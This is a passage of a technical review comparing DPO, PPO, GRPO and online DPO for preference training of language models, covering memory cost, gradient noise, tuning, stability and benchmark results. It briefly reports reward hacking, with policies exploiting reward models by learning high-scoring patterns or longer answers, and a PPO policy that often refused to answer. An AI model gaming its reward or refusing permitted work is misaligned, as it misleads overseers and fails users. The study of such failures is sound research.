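PPO keeps four networks in memory. It trains the policy and the value network, and leaves the reference model and the reward model frozen. A trained network takes several times as much memory as a frozen one, because the optimiser also stores a gradient and running averages for every weight. Huang and colleagues had to move both frozen networks out of GPU memory to train their 6.9-billion-parameter models, even on machines with eight H100 GPUs.

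DPO needs only two models, the policy being trained and a reference model. Because the answers in its training data are fixed, developers can compute the reference model's probabilities for them in advance and then unload that model.

DPO also saves time. In Huang and colleagues' study, a DPO run made one pass over 92,858 stored pairs, while PPO required training a reward model on the same pairs and then generating a million summaries token by token. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes another reinforcement learning method, reports that DPO ran faster and used less peak memory than PPO with 2.8-billion-parameter models.

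DPO's reputation for stability may be partly due to its lower training cost. A team that can afford one PPO run can afford several DPO runs, so a bad choice of settings matters less.

### The normalising term

Section 5.2 of the DPO paper offers a mathematical explanation of PPO's instability. Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the KL-regularised objective using the implicit reward that belongs to the reward model:

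$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The new part is β log Z(x), the normalising term from DPO's derivation. Leaving it out changes how noisy training is, but not which policy is best.

Reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from sampled answers. In the simplest version, each update pushes up the probability of a sampled answer in proportion to its reward. If all the rewards are large and positive, every sampled answer gets a strong push, and only an average over many samples shows which answers were better. Subtracting a typical reward, called a baseline, from each reward removes most of this noise.

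To show the size of the effect, we can add 10 to each reward in the three-answer prompt from earlier sections. The rewards of A, B and C become 11, 10 and 9, with β = 1. The table gives the gradient for A's score in a tabular policy at the start of training, estimated from one sampled answer.

| Baseline | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 4.3 |
| Normalising term (10.14) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
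| Average reward (9.9) | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Without a baseline, the estimate would need about 300 times as many samples to be as precise as it is with the normalising term. At the best policy, every penalised score equals the normalising term, β log Z, so subtracting it removes the noise completely.

Z is infeasible to compute for real language, so PPO needs a substitute for the normalising term. One option is a learned value network, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that this can be difficult to train. Earlier work instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating the normalising term from a single sample. DPO needs neither, because the term cancels out of its loss.

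The algebra is correct, but the section doesn't measure how much of PPO's instability comes from this source. In the example, the average reward is nearly as good a baseline as the normalising term, and one can estimate it by sampling a few answers per prompt. No baseline can correct a reward model's errors or stop the data from changing as the policy changes.

### What DPO's loss guarantees

DPO's gradient on a stored pair is exact because DPO doesn't sample from the policy. Some randomness remains in the labels and in the order of the pairs. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) count the lower noise as an advantage, but note that there is no theoretical guarantee that a lower DPO loss brings a higher expected reward.

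The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin always lies between −1 and 0, which limits the influence of a single badly ranked pair. In PPO, an extreme reward score can dominate a batch unless the implementation rescales or clips it. The DPO loss is also convex in the margin, so training couldn't get stuck in a local minimum if it could adjust the margin directly.

But training adjusts the network's weights, and the loss isn't convex in those. Suppose the margin is the product of two weights, u and v. Setting both to 1 or both to −1 gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient is also zero there, so training that started at that point wouldn't change the weights.

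DPO runs can also collapse. In a study where most DPO runs used freshly generated answers, Lanchantin and colleagues report "frequent instabilities" in which learning suddenly diverged. They reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus epsilon. If a gradient shrinks from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ leaves the step almost unchanged, whereas an epsilon of 10⁻⁴ cuts it by about 99%. DPO's gradients shrink as margins grow, so with a small epsilon the optimiser may keep taking full-sized steps in directions that are mostly noise.

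### How much tuning does each method need?

PPO for language models depends on many small implementation choices. Huang and colleagues describe more than 20, such as switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the ratio ρ_t differs from 1 even before the policy has changed. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training library, lists 11 techniques for stabilising PPO. *AlpacaFarm* found that a common way of rescaling advantages made training unstable when batches were small. Lambert notes that open-source tools differ widely in these details, so the "PPO" results in two papers may come from rather different algorithms.

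Zheng and colleagues show that a PPO run can fail even when its loss and reward look good. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with a basic version of PPO. The training loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 didn't find the answers better. The policy had learned patterns that earned high scores, and its answers had become longer and more predictable. These changes, along with the KL divergence, revealed the collapse.

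Zheng and colleagues' improved version of PPO, PPO-max, rescales and clips the rewards, trains the value network before the policy starts to change, and applies the KL penalty to each token. It ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. They consider the penalty critical, although they report that Anthropic had used a much smaller one and found little effect. They also warn that stable training doesn't guarantee better results.

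PPO doesn't always need extensive tuning. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, at three model sizes and with four random seeds, which fix random choices such as the order of the data. Their method worked well for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. But two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model reached higher penalised rewards than the others, even though GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had started to leave out the spaces between words. The reward model may explain this failure better than PPO does, since at that size it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% at the larger sizes.

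Rafailov and colleagues say DPO needs "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". In their sentiment experiment, they tried four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, and also tuned PPO's other settings. They found DPO's summaries less sensitive than PPO's to sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a trained model picks its tokens. This is useful, but it concerns the model's use after training.

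Later studies give a mixed picture of DPO:

- **Learning rate.** *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ caused spikes in the gradients, while a tenth of that was too slow to reach a good solution in three passes over the data. For small models on paraphrase detection, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only small differences between learning rates.
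- **β.** In the legal study, accuracy was 70.1% at β = 0.01 and 71.8% at 0.05, and the usual value of 0.1 did best. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) tested a DPO variant and found that the best β differed between benchmarks. *β-DPO* (2024) got better results by adjusting β during training than by fixing it.
- **Number of passes.** The legal study did best with three passes over the data, whereas weakly penalised summarisation models in the previous section often peaked before finishing one.
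- **Source of the pairs.** *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites earlier findings that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to the quality of its data, and to a mismatch between those data and the base model's original domain.

DPO has fewer settings to tune than PPO, but they still affect its results. Its dependence on a stored set of preference pairs is probably the more serious weakness. PPO's reward model also learns from stored pairs, but the policy then trains on answers it generates itself.

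### Is the problem PPO or reinforcement learning?

Many of PPO's stabilising techniques may be unnecessary for language models. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that these techniques were designed to control large, noisy updates in policies that start from random weights. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so such updates should be rare. In their experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it did no harm. Raising λ from 0 to 1, which reduces bias but adds noise, steadily improved the reward.

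"Back to Basics" recommends REINFORCE, a much older algorithm than PPO that treats the whole answer as one decision. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the answer's penalised reward minus a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. It doesn't use clipping. It also has no value network, so it needs three networks in memory instead of PPO's four. A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several answers per prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each answer's baseline. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best one has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4.

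Both versions earned higher rewards than PPO in these experiments. The PPO baseline may have been weak, since its answers on one dataset averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE.

These results conflict less than they seem to with section 5.2 of the DPO paper, where Rafailov and colleagues attribute instability to noisy gradients. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract a baseline even at λ = 1, so their experiments show that a simple baseline can be enough, not that training works without one. RLOO therefore largely solves the problem of noisy gradients while remaining a reinforcement learning method.

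Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now widely used to train models that reason before answering, works similarly. It scores a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average from each score. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give advantages of −2, −1, 0 and 3, each three quarters of RLOO's.

To separate the effect of the loss from that of fresh data, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with online DPO, both on newly generated answers. In maths training, the variety of the model's next-token choices fell sharply under both losses. In chat training, answers generally got longer because the reward model gave long ones higher scores. When the reference model stayed fixed during maths training, online DPO's answers also sometimes became extremely short, and accuracy fell with them. So some of the instability blamed on PPO comes from training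 on the policy's own output, whichever loss is used.

Sampling new answers during training can also prevent failures. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to produce audio settings in a fixed format. With a low β, offline DPO often broke the format, which the paper attributes partly to likelihood displacement. GRPO never broke it, even without a KL penalty. The comparison favours GRPO because its reward explicitly penalised format errors, but it also shows an advantage of sampling. A new kind of mistake can be corrected as soon as the policy starts making it, whereas DPO's fixed pairs may contain no example of that mistake.

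### Do repeated runs agree?

*REBEL* trained DPO and PPO summarisation models with three seeds each. The table shows the standard deviation across seeds.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 1.4B model (percentage points) | 1.79 | 1.42 |
| Win rate, 2.8B model (percentage points) | 1.63 | 1.30 |
| KL divergence, 1.4B model | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| KL divergence, 2.8B model | 1.25 | 0.55 |

DPO varied slightly more than PPO, but three seeds are too few to establish a difference. GPT-4 judged only 600 summaries, so sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference was larger for KL divergence at 2.8 billion parameters because DPO moved more than twice as far from the reference model. In relative terms, both methods varied by about 2%.

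Other studies also found that DPO's scores changed little between seeds. The legal study reports 72.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three seeds, and the 2024 study of length bias found only marginal changes. Huang and colleagues trained DPO with four seeds at each of three sizes, and in every case its implicit reward ranked held-out pairs less accurately than a separate reward model did. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports similar win rates across two seeds for each of three DPO variants and leaves broader replication to future work.

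Similar scores don't show that two runs produced similar policies, because two models can each win half their comparisons while giving different answers to most prompts. A better test would give the same prompts to models from several runs and measure how often their answers agree in substance. It would also repeat the labelling, since a new seed changes the order of the pairs but not the preferences that labellers recorded.

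In theory, DPO runs may disagree because many policies can share the lowest DPO loss, as in the earlier three-answer examples and a similar one in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Training may still produce the same policy every time, but that consistency would come from the starting weights and the training algorithm, not from people's preferences.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that DPO is easier to train than PPO, at least when DPO uses a fixed dataset. It doesn't show that DPO determines the final policy more reliably.

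## Which method gives better models?

If DPO and PPO differ only in how easily they reach a shared optimum, well-tuned runs on the same preferences should give about equally good models. The first comparison put DPO slightly ahead. Later studies that spent more effort on PPO mostly put PPO ahead, with a small lead on general benchmarks and a large one in programming. Much of that lead disappears when DPO trains on fresh answers from the current policy, which suggests that the lead comes more from the data than from the loss.

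### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The classifier that labelled the pairs also supplied the true reward, so they could plot average reward against KL divergence. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even against a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version had no reward model, so its lower reward came from failing to reach the best policy for its own objective, not from reward-model errors.

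The classifier in this task always marked the more positive continuation as better, and DPO's loss has no finite best margin when labels are this one-sided. DPO still did well, so runs of limited length at several values of β were evidently enough to find good policies.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's, with each method at its best sampling temperature. People chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

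The dialogue task had no adequate PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature with which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B model. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 128 answers, and DPO did as well or better. They treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, partly because both optimise the same reward, but this doesn't show how a well-tuned PPO run would have done. So only two of the three tasks tested PPO itself, and no model had more than 6 billion parameters.

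### A stronger PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, start by asking why DPO models led many academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude came from RLHF with PPO. They first argue that minimising DPO's loss can produce every policy that PPO could find, plus others that PPO couldn't.

In their example, as in the one by Song and colleagues, the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C. Here, though, the only label marks A as better than B, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO can't produce this policy, because the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

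The proof depends on C having a reference probability of exactly zero. If the reference model instead writes C 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the result changes. No label involves C, so a reward model can score C 0.61 points above A without raising its loss. At β = 0.1, the best policy for that reward model writes C nine times as often as A, as in the example. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods for an ordinary language model, which gives every response a nonzero probability.

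DPO and PPO may still produce different models because they train differently. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that the data didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 11% to 23%, whereas PPO kept such answers rare and found the best policy. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty applied to the answers it generates during training.

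Their results on real dialogue fit that explanation poorly. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and scored its answers with a reward model that neither method had used in training. The score was 0.532 before preference training, 0.611 after DPO and 0.718 after PPO. In a separate test of β, PPO scored 0.705 with no KL penalty, still well above every DPO run, so most of its lead on this task must come from something else.

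GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human judges gave PPO a somewhat larger lead, 45 to 29.

The clearest differences appeared on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness scores are relative to an existing model trained for this dataset.

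| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
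| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers brings the reference model closer to the data. This helped DPO a great deal, while PPO was already safe without it. But PPO also depends on its data. When Xu and colleagues removed both kinds of matched pairs, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04 because the reward model learned only about safety and the policy often refused to answer.

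### Programming, and what made PPO work

For programming, Xu and colleagues used test cases instead of preferences. The next table gives results for Code Llama 34B. APPS scores are the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs. For CodeContest, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits up to ten that pass the public tests.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
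|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on stored programs | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| DPO on newly generated programs | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass over the stored CodeContest programs, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO beat AlphaCode, a specialised system with 41 billion parameters that scored 16.4%. But with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved slightly fewer APPS problems than fine-tuning alone at every level of difficulty, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that PPO won everywhere.

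These experiments also gave the methods different information. PPO used the test results for each new program as its reward, so it needed no reward model. On CodeContest, DPO was trained only on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The comparison is useful to a developer choosing a method for code, but it doesn't show what the two methods learn from the same preferences.

Three changes made PPO competitive, and they mattered far more for code than for dialogue.

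| PPO version, each adding to the last | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so a few extreme rewards can't dominate an update. Larger batches make each update less noisy by averaging over more answers. The moving reference model is a running average of the policy's weights, which lets the policy move further from its starting point before the KL penalty stops it. With this last change, PPO no longer optimises exactly the objective from which DPO was derived.

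The basic version of PPO cut a programming model's score on introductory problems by more than half. If Xu and colleagues had tested only that version, they would have concluded that PPO badly harms such a model. Other published comparisons may also reflect how much work went into PPO. On dialogue, however, even the basic version beat DPO.

### How much the algorithm matters beside the data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the comparison that best fits the prediction of equal results. They started both methods from Tülu 2 13B, used the same labelled pairs to train the DPO model and PPO's reward model, and measured the results on 11 benchmarks. They then varied the data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn.

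| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.8 |
| DPO on the worst of 14 datasets (Chatbot Arena 2024) | 51.5 |
| DPO on the best dataset (UltraFeedback) | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 70B reward model | 62.8 |
| The same, with added maths and coding prompts | 62.4 |

The choice of dataset changed DPO's average score by 9.5 points. Switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset added 1.2 points, and a reward model five times the size added another 0.6. The amount of data mattered less than its quality. DPO scored 58.0 with the 9,270 pairs in HelpSteer, which rates several aspects of each answer separately, and almost the same with 158,530 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset.

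PPO beat DPO on all five datasets where Ivison and colleagues tried both, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. The difference is statistically significant but small. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 higher in safety, but that lead came from one dataset, the 2023 Chatbot Arena conversations, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower on average.

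One possible reason for the reasoning gains is that PPO models wrote out their working far more often, even without examples showing how. DPO can teach this habit only if its stored pairs contain it, whereas PPO can reinforce it whenever the policy produces it and the reward model scores it highly.

Better reward models brought only limited gains. Training the 13B reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the scores of policies trained against it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. The 70B reward model mainly helped with school maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Accuracy reached 62% when the policy was also trained on prompts from the maths benchmark's training set. DPO can't use such prompts unless someone first collects labelled answers to them.

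With Llama 3 8B as the base model, PPO again scored higher than DPO, averaging 64.9 against 64.1, and it reached 65.8 with the larger reward model. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but the reported scores favour PPO. Adding the mixed prompts to the set-up with the larger reward model cut the average to 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3. PPO's small average advantage therefore comes with some risk of making the model worse.

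### Keeping the loss and changing the answers

PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in training on fresh answers from the policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated these two differences by using the same loss throughout. It applied IPO, the DPO variant with a finite target margin, either to stored pairs or to pairs the policy had just written.

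The design also gave both policies the same preference information. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and labelled the stored pairs. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy trained on its own answers, labelled by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same stored pairs, so it received no new judgements from the larger model.

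On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate, and at the same KL divergence it generally gave better answers. The gap was widest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline runs but barely tuned the online ones, so the comparison if anything favoured offline training. They then tested five explanations:

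- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline. This brought little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena conversations. In the original order, the same pairs reproduce the online run exactly.
- **Better answers.** Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policy improved only slightly on the starting model. The trained policy stayed far worse than the policy that had written its data.
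- **More accurate ranking.** Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies about half or fewer, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among offline policies, ranking accuracy and win rate were hardly related.
- **The contrast in the loss.** A loss that only imitates the better of two answers still left a gap on most datasets. With this loss, though, shuffled online data closed most of it.
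- **Model size.** The gap shrank slowly as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

The shuffling result is the most informative. Both runs used identical pairs, so the online run did better because it trained on each answer while the policy was still likely to write it. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers can be slightly out of date.

Offline training did improve when each pair included at least one answer from the starting model, rather than two from later policies. This agrees with the SafeRLHF results, where DPO improved once the reference model was closer to the data. Xu and colleagues found an even larger effect on APPS. DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained Code Llama 13B and 12.8% when it started from a version fine-tuned on the dataset's solutions. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively, so fine-tuning first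 reduced DPO's deficit from 13.6 percentage points to 2.3.

Tang and colleagues used IPO rather than DPO or PPO, and a model judged the outputs. Their conclusion applies to DPO only if DPO behaves like IPO in this respect, but direct tests of online DPO suggest that it does.

### How much of the gap fresh answers close

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, 2024) turns DPO into an online method. At each step, the current policy generates two answers, a separate language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Human judges preferred the online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC to the offline versions about 66% of the time. They also preferred the online versions to RLHF, but better labels may explain part of that advantage, because the separate model labelled every new pair directly while RLHF relied on a reward model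 fitted beforehand.

Lanchantin and colleagues removed that difference by using the same source of labels for every method. In their offline runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all its answers before training began. A program checked the maths answers, and the same reward model scored the chat answers in every run. The table shows their results for DPO and GRPO beside those of Xu and colleagues for repeated rounds of DPO and PPO.

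| Study and test | Offline DPO | DPO on fresh answers | PPO or GRPO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue score | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 63% |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContest | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 14% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Math500 | 53.7% | 58.7% | 58.1% | all |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o judge) | 38.3% | 60.1% | 55.0% | all |
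| Lanchantin and colleagues, Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 | 76% |

Fresh answers close most or all of the gap in every row except programming. They don't have to be completely fresh. DPO still reached 58.9% on Math500 when Lanchantin and colleagues updated the answer-writing model only once every 100 training steps.

Fresh answers may have done so little for code because the preferred answers on hard problems weren't fresh. For APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem, and when all five failed, they paired those failures with a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped a problem if the model had no correct answer of its own. This difference could explain the conflicting results, though nobody has tested it directly.

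Online DPO loses much of DPO's simplicity because it needs fresh samples throughout training and something to label them, usually a reward model. It keeps DPO's loss, which takes the place of PPO in RLHF. Online DPO performs about as well as GRPO, which supports the claim that DPO and RLHF have much the same target policy. The ordinary offline form of DPO performs worse, as Swamy and colleagues also found for summaries.

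### Who decides which answer won?

Many of these comparisons use a language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the winner. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's using two different prompts. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when the prompt asked which one better covered the post's main points, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. People chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues preferred the second prompt because its results were closer to people's choices, and they used it to measure the 61% and 57% win rates.

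GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of these pairs, and people agreed with each other on 65%. By that standard, GPT-4 is as good a judge as another person, but neither is reliable enough to detect a difference of a few points without many comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4 agreed with people only about 60% of the time.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' study, the best method depended on which model judged the answers. On Arena-Hard, an older version of GPT-4 scored online DPO at 62.8 and GRPO at 59.1, while GPT-4o scored them at 50.4 and 54.3. Both judges scored offline DPO far lower, so that finding is much more reliable than any ranking of the two online methods.

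Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem. On maths, offline DPO scored about 5 points lower than the online methods, and the difference between online DPO and GRPO was within the margin of error.

### What developers use

Lambert thinks DPO's main effect was to make preference training accessible to more people, because it is cheaper and easier to implement. Ivison and colleagues recommend PPO with a large reward model for the best results, but in their experiments, DPO on good data achieved 4.2 of the 6 points that their full recipe gained.

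Recent open models often use DPO as one of several training stages. In Olmo 3, it comes after supervised fine-tuning and before a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and code, where a program can check the answer. Instella-MoE also has a DPO stage. Both models train on pairs of responses, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, so DPO is as much a low-compute way to pass on the stronger model's abilities as a way to learn people's preferences.

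Reinforcement learning has taken over most visibly in training models that reason at length before answering. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity to its success there. Automatic checking labels every new answer accurately with almost no effort, which removes the main reason for working from stored pairs. It also removes the need for a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that DPO's loss would work about as well here, and that updating the answer-writing model only occasionally would save time by letting developers generate answers in parallel.

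Closed models add little evidence. ChatGPT and Claude, which Xu and colleagues could cite as successes for PPO, also differed from academic models in size, data and staffing. The companies behind today's leading closed models rarely publish their preference data, exact losses or failed runs, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' quality is due to the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning.
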